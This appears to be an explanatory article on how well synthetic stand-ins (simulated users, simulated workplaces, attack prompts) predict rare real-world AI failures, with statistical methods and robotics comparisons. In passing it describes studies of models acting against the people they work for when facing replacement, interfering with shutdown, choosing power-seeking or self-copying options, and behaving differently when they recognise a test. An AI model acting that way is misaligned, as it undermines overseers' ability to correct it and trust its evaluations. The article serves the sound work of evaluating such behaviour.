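# Whether synthetic test cases predict how AI models behave in rare real situations

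## What a synthetic stand-in is and why rare cases call for one

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests how the model behaves in situations that rarely arise, such as a conversation with a user in a psychotic episode, a request for help making a poison, or a chance to hide a message from its employer while working as an automated office assistant. Evaluators seldom observe enough real cases to study, so they write, generate or simulate them and assume that the model would act in much the same way in a real situation. How far that assumption holds depends on the kind of test and on what the evaluators want to conclude from it.

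They take the risk because a test built from ordinary conversations will usually miss a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation out of every 100,000. An evaluator who reads 1,000 ordinary conversations has a 99% chance of finding no failures (0.99999 to the power 1,000 is about 0.99), yet a service with ten million conversations a day will produce about 100 of them daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A small test therefore misses failures even when its queries come from exactly the same mix as the real ones. Larger samples catch rarer failures, but they have the same limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own large-sample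 method is unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations when it samples a million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

Rates of this order occur in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the study's estimate comes to about 76,000 with that potential.

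### Building the situation instead of waiting for it

A *stand-in* is an input or environment that evaluators build or choose to represent a real situation they cannot observe often enough. The *real case* is the situation as it arises in actual use, with real people, systems and consequences. The main kinds of stand-in are these:

- Constructed questions: questions with known answers, often about facts that few texts mention.
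- Attack prompts: requests worded to make a model do what its developer has forbidden.
- Simulated users: a second language model plays a person over many turns of conversation.
- Simulated workplaces: invented inboxes, files and software tools among which the model acts.
- Recreated incidents: a failure that really happened, rebuilt so that evaluators can run it again.
- Replayed conversations: recorded exchanges with real users, which a new model continues from a chosen point.

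OpenAI needed a stand-in for real cases to test how its models handle mental-health emergencies. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT indicated possible psychosis or mania. Because such conversations are so rare, OpenAI supplements its measurements of real use by scoring its models on a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw a bad response.

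Besides making up for the scarcity of real cases, stand-ins give evaluators control over test conditions. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated settings in which a model could act against the wishes of the people it worked for. They independently varied 12 features of these settings, such as whether the model faced replacement, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Ordinary traffic would never supply thousands of examples of the same scene with and without the threat of replacement. A fixed stand-in also lets evaluators run the identical test on next year's model.

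Synthetic cases also avoid harm that live testing could cause. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested chatbots on 90 conversations with simulated users at different levels of suicide risk, so no person in crisis had to receive a possibly dangerous answer. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) took a similar approach to chatbots sold as companions. It used no personal data and did not need the vendors' cooperation, which matters to outsiders without access to private logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, observe that an unreleased model that acts through software tools could leak sensitive information or damage files if tested on real systems, and those are the harms the test should forecast.

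### Three senses of "rare"

Researchers use the word "rare" for three different things, and a stand-in helps with each to a different degree.

A situation is *rare in use* when it seldom comes up in deployment, as with the psychotic episode. The threshold for rarity is relative. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey of testing for self-driving cars, cites a definition of a rare situation as one that will still occur often enough across a full fleet to cause trouble.

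A fact is *rare in training data* when few of the texts from which a model learned contain it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts such facts into four overlapping groups: those in languages and dialects with little written text, those from cultures with a small presence online, those in specialist subjects such as uncommon diseases and local statutes, and those that are too recent or too long forgotten. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five openly available models on 791,060 little-documented facts in Arabic and English, and each model failed to show knowledge of 67% to 93% of them in each language. Facts that are rare in training data can still come up often in use. For example, a clinic in Addis Ababa may ask every day about something that the training texts hardly mention.

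A failure is *never yet seen* when testing has not produced anything of its kind. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compare the tester to a naturalist who has recorded some animals and wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a new species, and they develop a statistical method to bound the corresponding chance for failures. Stand-ins help least with these failures, because evaluators mostly build situations they have already imagined. A simulation with enough freedom can still surprise its makers, but few tests allow for that. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 standard safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, while two looked for wholly unforeseen risks.

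### What a stand-in can measure

For failures that are rare in use, it helps to split the overall rate into two factors:

deployment failure rate = situation frequency × conditional failure rate, summed over all kinds of situation.

The *situation frequency* is how often a kind of situation arises in deployment. The *conditional failure rate* is how often the model fails when that situation arises. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a user with signs of mania, and the model responds badly in one in ten of those conversations. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 100,000 conversations, as in the example above. An evaluator who builds 1,000 conversations with manic users should see about 100 failures to study.

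But the evaluator put mania in every test conversation, so the results don't measure how often it comes up in life. If the true frequency were one in 1,000, the same test result would mean 1,000 failures a day on the ten-million-conversation service instead of 100. At best, a stand-in measures the conditional failure rate. The situation frequency has to come from real traffic, where rarity again makes measurement difficult. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for an uncommon disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people raises about 100 false alarms for every true case.

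Test scores can badly mislead a reader who doesn't know how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. On a standard set of harmful requests, it refused 81% of those for sexual content and 85% of those concerning violence or extremism. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content had a prevalence of 5.9% and violence or extremism 0.8%. Yu and colleagues multiplied each prevalence by the share of requests the model didn't refuse. They estimated that unrefused requests would make up 1.15% of queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence or extremism, about a tenfold difference. They offer these figures only as an illustration, since WildChat's users are not a fair sample of everyone. The calculation also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses those in the test.

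That last assumption is *transfer*, meaning that behaviour on the stand-in agrees with behaviour in the real case. Every use of a stand-in depends on it to some extent. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says that simulated deployments must be realistic enough that what a model does in them indicates what it would do in similar real situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and performance in the real world.

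Results from a synthetic stand-in can fail to transfer to the real case for several reasons, including low fidelity. *Fidelity* is how closely a stand-in matches the real case in the features that affect the model's behaviour, so a stand-in can be unrealistic in other ways without losing fidelity. For example, an invented company name in a simulated inbox may do no harm. But if the inbox is too tidy, the model may recognise that it is in a test, and some models behave differently when they do.

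*Coverage* is the share of real situations that the test set represents at all. Suppose that, besides the manic users, one conversation in 100 concerns a family's debts, and the model gives ruinous advice in one of every 1,000 of those. The total then rises from one failure per 100,000 conversations to two. A test set made up only of manic users, however lifelike, would miss half the failures.

Finally, the *grader* is the person or model that labels each response as a failure or not. Good grading is not evidence of good fidelity. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians who rated the chatbots' safety agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A model acting as grader agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. Yet the same clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users were, so the dependable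 labels don't show whether the chatbots would have responded the same way to people in a real crisis.

### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

Evaluators draw conclusions of very different strength from the same kind of test, the weakest being that a failure is possible. One clear instance establishes this, however contrived the scene, provided the claim is limited to that scene. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evaluation Differential* that such a claim holds even when a model behaves differently in tests than in use, but that a claim about how common the behaviour is in deployment needs separate evidence. Finding no failures proves much less than finding one, because a slightly different scene might have produced a failure.

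A stronger claim is that model A fails more often than model B. A single failure by A cannot support this claim, and often two failure rates cannot either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that percentages from red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make models misbehave, are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it validly. Scoring one system on a single try per prompt and another on the best of many tries is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

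Even a fair comparison of two models holds only for the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a test contains only hard versions of a situation, which make up 1% of its real occurrences. Model A fails on 40% of the hard versions and 1% of the mild ones, while model B fails on 20% and 2%. B fails half as often as A in the test, but in real use B fails about 2.2% of the time and A about 1.4%. Models with similar scores can also differ in reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

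The next claim is that a failure will occur at a given rate. A test can rank two models correctly and still be far off on the rate, because hard cases make both fail more often. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult mental-health conversations are "not representative of average production traffic". On that test set, the share of responses that fell short dropped from 73% with the earlier version of GPT-5 to 8% with the updated one, a reduction of 89%. The company estimated a reduction of 65% in real traffic, so the test got the direction right but overstated the size of the improvement. Williams and colleagues score forecasts of direction and rate separately, and treat accuracy about the rate as the more ambitious standard.

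The strongest claim is about why the failure occurs. Knowing the cause allows predictions about situations that nobody has tested, but a failure rate alone does not identify the cause. For example, if a newly trained model interferes less with attempts to shut it down, it may care less about its own survival, or it may have become more reluctant to disturb any process that people have set up. These two explanations lead to different predictions when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown.

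The way evaluators build stand-ins can make the problem worse. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in their first versions, so they modified the scenarios until some appeared. They consider this acceptable for showing that safeguards can fail, but warn that it can mislead anyone trying to learn why a model misbehaves. If a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat, misbehaviour is likely to fall somewhat. But some fall was likely whatever the researcher removed, because the scenario was chosen for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour. To reduce this bias, the team tested its modifications on randomly drawn combinations of features and randomly chosen models, instead of on the combination most likely to produce misbehaviour.

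All claims, weak or strong, become harder to support as the stakes rise. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of dangerous traits, such as strategic deception and self-replication, in systems available up to mid-2025. None of the studies had high external validity, meaning good reason to expect its findings to hold in real deployment. Uuk and colleagues think responsible research may never achieve it for the most dangerous traits.

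## How to check a stand-in against the real thing

If evaluators have some real cases, they can test whether results on a stand-in carry over to them. They run the same models on the stand-in and on matching real cases, grade both sets of results by the same rule, and see how far the results agree. Robotics researchers have long run such paired tests, because a robot can repeat one task in a simulator and in a room. Evaluators can't repeat a real conversation this way by putting a person in crisis through it with five chatbots.

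In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested robots that had to find their way across a room. They first set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a laboratory as the real cases. They then built the stand-in by scanning each arrangement with a 3D camera and loading the scans into Habitat, a simulator used in a 2019 research competition. Nine navigation models attempted journeys with the same starting points and goals in the laboratory and in the simulator. Each model made every journey three times, because a robot's wheels and sensors behave slightly differently each time. In both settings, a run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

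Matching the simulated cases to the real ones lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the simulator. If the simulated rooms had been emptier than the real ones, better results in simulation might only have meant that the task was easier. The models also need to differ in ability, since nine equally good models have no true ranking for a simulator to reproduce.

### Scoring the agreement

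Suppose that four chatbots each face 1,000 situations twice, once as a stand-in and once for real.

| Model | Failed on the stand-in | Failed in the real case | Passed the stand-in but failed in the real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| B | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| C | 300 (30%) | 30 (3%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| D | 400 (40%) | 40 (4%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |

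*Rank correlation* measures whether the stand-in puts the models in the right order. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two orders. Every model in the table has the same place in both, so ρ is 1. If A and B exchanged their real results, d would be 1 for each of them and ρ would fall to 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A complete reversal gives −1. Kendall's tau, an alternative, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The same exchange reverses one pair out of six and gives 0.67. Many studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line. It is also 1 for this table.

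The stand-in's failure rates are ten times too high, which none of these correlations measures. The *error in the rate* is the stand-in rate divided by the real rate, and it is 10 for every model here. An evaluator who took A's 10% as a forecast would choose the best model but expect ten times too many failures. If the ratio were always 10, the evaluator could divide by it, but they need real cases to check whether it will hold for the next model.

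For rare failures, the ratio of the simulated rate to the real one is a better measure of error than the difference between them. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, uses the mean bias error, which is the average of each simulated rate minus the real one. For the rates in the table, this error is 22.5 percentage points. If every rate were a thousand times smaller, it would be 0.0225 points and look negligible, but the forecast would still be off by a factor of ten.

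The last column gives the share of simulated passes where the model failed the matching real case. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this False Clearance Risk. It is 1% for all four models, but a pass is more informative for some than for others. D fails in 4% of real cases overall, but in only 1% of those where it passed the stand-in. A fails in 1% of real cases whether or not it passed the stand-in, so a pass doesn't help predict how it will do in the matching real case. Nine of A's ten real failures came in situations where it had passed the stand-in. Evaluators can calculate the other measures from totals, but for this one they have to match simulated and real cases one by one.

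### Artificial damage and natural change in photographs

Around 2020, researchers in image recognition disagreed about whether artificially damaged photographs were a good stand-in for natural variety. Programs that name the object in a picture often do worse on pictures unlike those they learned from. To measure this with little effort, researchers took test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and added noise, blur or artificial fog, or altered the pixels specifically to cause errors. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared results on such pictures with results on unaltered photographs from new sources, including ImageNetV2, a collection made to reproduce the original test. The study covered 204 models and 213 test conditions.

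Comparing raw scores would have made almost any test look predictive, because better models do better on nearly everything. Among models with no special training for robustness, for example, accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore measured *effective robustness*, a model's accuracy on the changed pictures minus the accuracy expected from its ordinary score. A model that should get 70% and gets 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points. By this measure, robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and robustness to the calculated alterations had practically no correlation with it (−0.05).

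The same problem can arise with chatbots. A set of invented emergencies may rank models correctly only because the stronger models are better at everything. In that case a general exam would have ranked them just as well.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* with cases in which transfer did occur. They collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and found that every method that helped models with artificial corruptions also helped with these. Training on artificially distorted pictures also cut one model's error rate from 63.9% to 53.2% on 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions. But it helped little when models trained on North American shopfronts had to classify French ones. Error rates roughly doubled with every training method the team tried.

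The two sets of findings are compatible. Artificial blur was a good stand-in for real blur because both change a picture in the same way, but it does not reproduce the features of French architecture. Taori and colleagues found that some corruptions predicted particular natural changes better than others did, though none was consistently reliable. Evaluators therefore need new evidence when they take a stand-in validated for one kind of real case and use it for another.

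### Tuning a simulator to match a robot

Kadian and colleagues found that success in their simulator, with the competition's settings, hardly predicted real success, with a correlation of 0.18 between the two rates. All but one of the nine models succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. This was partly because of a flaw in the simulated physics. Simulated robots slid along walls they hit, and models had learned to take shortcuts this way, but real robots stop on contact. When the team switched off sliding and set the simulated motor noise to zero, the correlation rose to 0.844.

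Real motors are noisy, so zero is a surprising setting. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the noise did not match real conditions. Adding a realistic-looking feature can apparently make a simulator worse at predicting behaviour. The team also chose, from a grid of 22, the settings that gave the highest correlation for those nine models in that room, so a fresh set of models would give a fairer estimate of the tuned simulator's accuracy.

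Later studies have found anything from strong agreement between simulated and real results to a negative correlation. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), the correlation with real-robot results was −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for a simulation built to match the real set-up. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot-control models in three simulators and on a real robot arm, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.40 for the worst simulator to 0.70 for the best, but it varied widely between conditions. One simulator's ranking matched the real one exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but the correlation was zero when they changed the lighting or blurred the view. Briefly training the models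 on data from the best simulator raised its average to 0.875, but also adapted the models to the test.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.60 for five versions of robot software. If there were no ties, two of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. By contrast, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 across six models and 540 evaluations. The simulator's task was easier there, because it was given the robot's sequence of actions and only had to predict the results. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind used a simulator that generates video of the robot at work. It ranked eight models accurately, but the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, as in the invented table.

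Several of these studies also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each model, this measure looks at the other models that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and takes the largest gap in real performance. The score is the average of those gaps across all models. Swapping two models that perform almost equally therefore adds little to the score. But when failures are rare, every gap is small, so the measure no longer separates good rankings from bad ones. A stand-in that ranked the four invented chatbots in exactly the wrong order would score 0.025, where 0 is perfect. That is better than the 0.030 scored by the best of the three simulators in *A Practical Recipe*.

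### Passes that turn into real failures

Zhan and colleagues examined individual passes by sending commands to lamps in a simulated smart home and then in a real one, where a camera recorded what the lamps did. They first checked that the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one in that day's light. In the main comparison, all 240 simulated trials passed. In the real home, the lamp had not yet carried out the command in 42 trials (17.5%) when it was checked a fraction of a second later. When the team gave the lamps time to settle, none failed. The False Clearance Risk of the same simulated passes was therefore 17.5% or zero, depending on how soon the lamps had to carry out the command.

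A second simulator gave no extra protection because it agreed with the first in every case both could judge, and so missed the same real failures. Agreement between two stand-ins is weak evidence if both leave out the same real feature, in this case the lamp's delay. The team repeated the audit at two other sites and found no false clearances, but the cameras there couldn't time events to within a second. The software at those sites also waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.

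Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found errors in both directions. They ran a small self-driving vehicle around indoor tracks and a digital copy of it around simulated ones. They tested two driving systems, one that turned camera images directly into steering commands and another that used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and then planned a route around them.

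| Course | Driving system | Simulated failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Camera | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | Camera | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the simulator made the camera system look hopeless and the depth-sensor system look perfect, but in reality the camera system was safer. The numbers are small, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance, particularly the camera system's five failures against none. The team then drove a real vehicle with simulated obstacles inserted into its sensor data, and this reproduced the real failure counts in all six rows.

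Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, compared the same two dangerous events in AI-generated video, in a driving simulator and on a closed test track. The events were a car cutting in and a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road. Three driving models received video of each event and had to describe the danger and plan a path. On average, the models scored higher in simulation than on the track for the cut-in, and lower for the crossing.

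The models' ranking also changed between simulation and the track. Combining the study's component scores with its own formula puts Alpamayo-R1 ahead of OpenEMMA in simulation, by 0.60 to 0.32 on the cut-in and 0.31 to 0.29 on the crossing. On the track, OpenEMMA leads by 0.43 to 0.34 on the cut-in and 0.53 to 0.32 on the crossing. Chance may explain part of the reversal, since there was only one video for each event and setting. The track is also a stand-in for real traffic, because it used computer-controlled targets in place of other road users.

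### Relying on a stand-in where real cases are scarce

All these comparisons needed real outcomes, which are hard to get for rare cases. In the earlier example of users with signs of mania, an evaluator would have to search about ten million conversations to find 1,000 real cases. A large AI company could attempt this, but most outside evaluators could not. If no deployed model has yet produced a particular failure, there are no real examples to find. Real outcomes can be scarce even for ordinary tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, because the simulator was meant to replace real testing.

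Evaluators often check a stand-in on common cases and then rely on it for rare ones. Google DeepMind checked its video simulator on ordinary tabletop tasks, including some with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, before using it to search for hazards such as unsafe handling of a knife. The team reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour with a real robot, which confirmed that the behaviour was possible but did not measure how often it would occur.

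*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports that officials working on emergency planning became willing to use a simulation for hypothetical disruptions once it had reproduced how a crowd leaves a stadium after a graduation ceremony. The study calls this a "trust bootstrap". But the officials' greater confidence was not evidence that the simulation would be accurate in a disruption.

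The driving results of Lambertenghi and colleagues show how such a step can fail. On the easy course, simulation and reality agreed in every respect the table records. Someone who validated the simulator only on the easy course would have misjudged both systems on the hard course and the camera system in the new room. More runs on the easy course would not have revealed the problem, because the simulator's unrealistically clean sensor data mattered only when the obstacles were harder to detect. A stand-in can have the same weakness and still get a high overall score. If 999 of every 1,000 pairs are ordinary, a stand-in that is right on all of those and wrong on every rare case still agrees with reality 99.9% of the time.

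Evidence for the extra step has to address how rare cases differ from common ones. One source is knowledge of why a failure occurs. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs on the hard course succeeded, so the failures had come from perception. An evaluator therefore has reason to distrust the simulator wherever obstacles are hard to detect, including in situations that nobody has tried.

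Evaluators can also hold back one kind of case and try to predict it, as practice for predicting the rare one. Zhan and colleagues used their measurements to predict which passes would fail, and settled the predictions before testing them on an arrangement they had not physically measured, in which a door sensor switches on a lamp. The predictions beat a simpler baseline in all 11 sessions, but a plain table of past delays for each device beat the predictions in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. The test also did not cover appliances such as heaters, which were the researchers' concern. They chose lamps because a late response does no harm.

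When evaluators have no real outcomes to check against, they can still compare the test conditions with real ones. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the artificial rain that engineers use to test the sensors of self-driving cars. It cites measurements at one facility where a setting of 50 mm an hour delivered about 31. Engineers can find such an error without crash data. They would also need to check the size and speed of the drops, which affect the sensors too. This kind of comparison is useful only if evaluators already know which features of the real situation affect the system. They know much less about those features for a chatbot talking to a person in crisis than engineers know about rain.

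## Estimating how often a rare failure will happen

A test in which nothing goes wrong still limits how common a failure can be. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, evaluators set this chance to 5%:

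(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of operations.

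After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, which would allow 30,000 failures a day on a service with ten million daily conversations. After 1,000,000 conversations without a failure, the limit is 3 in a million, or 30 failures a day on the same service. To show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 100,000, evaluators need about 300,000 conversations without one.

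The limit holds only for the mix of cases in the test. Drug regulators use the same rule when no one in a trial has a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as one age group. If only 100 of an evaluator's 1,000 conversations involve teenagers, the limit for teenagers is 3%, not 0.3%. The test cases must also be independent. If 1,000 test conversations are variations on 50 templates, and the model responds the same way to every version of a template, then n is effectively 50 and the limit is 6%.

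### Oversampling and reweighting

Evaluators can avoid enormous samples by testing risky situations far more often than they arise, then correcting for having done so. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Each test case gets a weight:

w = share of the situation in deployment / share of the situation in the test set.

The estimated deployment failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed cases, divided by the total number of cases.

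Suppose a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 real conversations but half of a test set of 1,000. Each of its 500 test cases gets a weight equal to its real share divided by its test share, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the model fails in 20% of them, the 100 failures contribute 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 failures per 100,000 conversations, to the estimated failure rate. Multiplying the situation's frequency by the failure rate within it (1/10,000 × 20%) gives the same answer. An evaluator reading ordinary conversations would need about five million of them to find 100 such failures.

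The weights correct for how often the situation arises, but not for any difference between the model's behavior in synthetic and real instances of it. If the model fails in 20% of synthetic instances but only 2% of real ones, the true rate is 2 per million and the estimate is ten times too high. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval without correcting this error. With 1,000 synthetic instances, the 95% interval for the conditional failure rate runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%. With 100,000, it runs from about 19.8% to 20.2%. Weighting also cannot account for a situation that the test set omits.

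Estimates of how often the situation occurs can also be wrong. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test made of whole conversations would need the share of conversations, which neither figure gives. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

OpenAI chose its difficult mental-health conversations for their difficulty, so the updated GPT-5's 8% failure rate on them could be much higher than its rate on typical messages from people with these symptoms. Multiplying the 0.01% by that 8% gives 8 poor responses per million messages, which could therefore be much too high.

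*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested reweighting on cases where the true rate could be measured. Wu and Hilton fed small language models random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimated how often a model would choose a particular token next. They used more than four billion random inputs to measure the true rates, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Searching for inputs that produced the token, then reweighting them, worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain random sampling.

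These conditions were unusually favourable. Wu and Hilton had defined the input mix by formula, so they could calculate every weight exactly, but nobody can calculate the probability that a real user will send a given message. The failures were also single tokens, whereas a harmful answer may run to several paragraphs. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that even in this setting, the search often finds no suitable input for the rarest outputs, and the estimate falls to zero.

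### Forecasting from failures that have not happened yet

Jones and colleagues developed a method for cases where a test has produced no failures to reweight. Because a language model can answer the same query differently each time, the method measures each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a response will show the behaviour in question. A model may refuse two requests for a poison recipe on the first try, even though one would succeed once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. Measuring these probabilities shows how close a model is to failing, even when every response in the test was safe.

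The largest elicitation probability among a set of queries tends to rise as people send more of them, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. Suppose it is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so that the exponent shrinks by a third. If the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the largest probability will be about 10⁻²·⁷ (1 in 460) among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1 in 60) among 100,000.

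To make such forecasts, the team converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the share of queries S that exceed a given score approximately follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed. The team estimates a and b from the ten highest test scores, then extends the line to larger values of n.

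The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard distributions as the sample grows. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that gives this straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They acknowledge that a small test may not include scores extreme enough for the line to hold, and that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries the test included.

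In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for much larger sets of the rest. To save computing, it mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. It compared the extreme-value fit, which concentrates on the highest scores, with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average errors, converted into ratios between forecast and true values.

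| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | about 50-fold | about 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | about 20-fold | about 300-fold |

The extreme-value fit was much better than the log-normal method, but it was still imprecise. Its forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from about 140-fold to about 19-fold in forecasts of the highest value among 10,000 queries.

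Two further experiments used more natural measures of failure. The team repeatedly sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information, however it was worded. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

In the other experiment, the team generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, such as a sales or medical helper with a particular personality, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer would most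 need a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

In all these experiments, "deployment" meant a larger batch of queries from the same generator as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state that they do not study how results change when deployment queries differ from test queries. Their results therefore support extrapolating from a small sample to a large one of the same kind, but are not evidence that synthetic queries predict real ones. They suggest drawing test queries from past traffic or a small public trial, but note that attackers may adapt to a new model and other users may find new uses for it. The experiments also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six.

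### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

The probability that a model produces one fixed sentence is a crude measure of danger, since the model can give the same instructions in many different words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probability of any harmful response to a query. They apply importance sampling to the model's responses, whereas the earlier example applied it to situations.

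The method begins with an unsafe version of the model. The researchers compare the model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activity while it writes, which makes harmful responses more common. They sample responses from this version, and a grader labels each one. Every harmful response counts in proportion to

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

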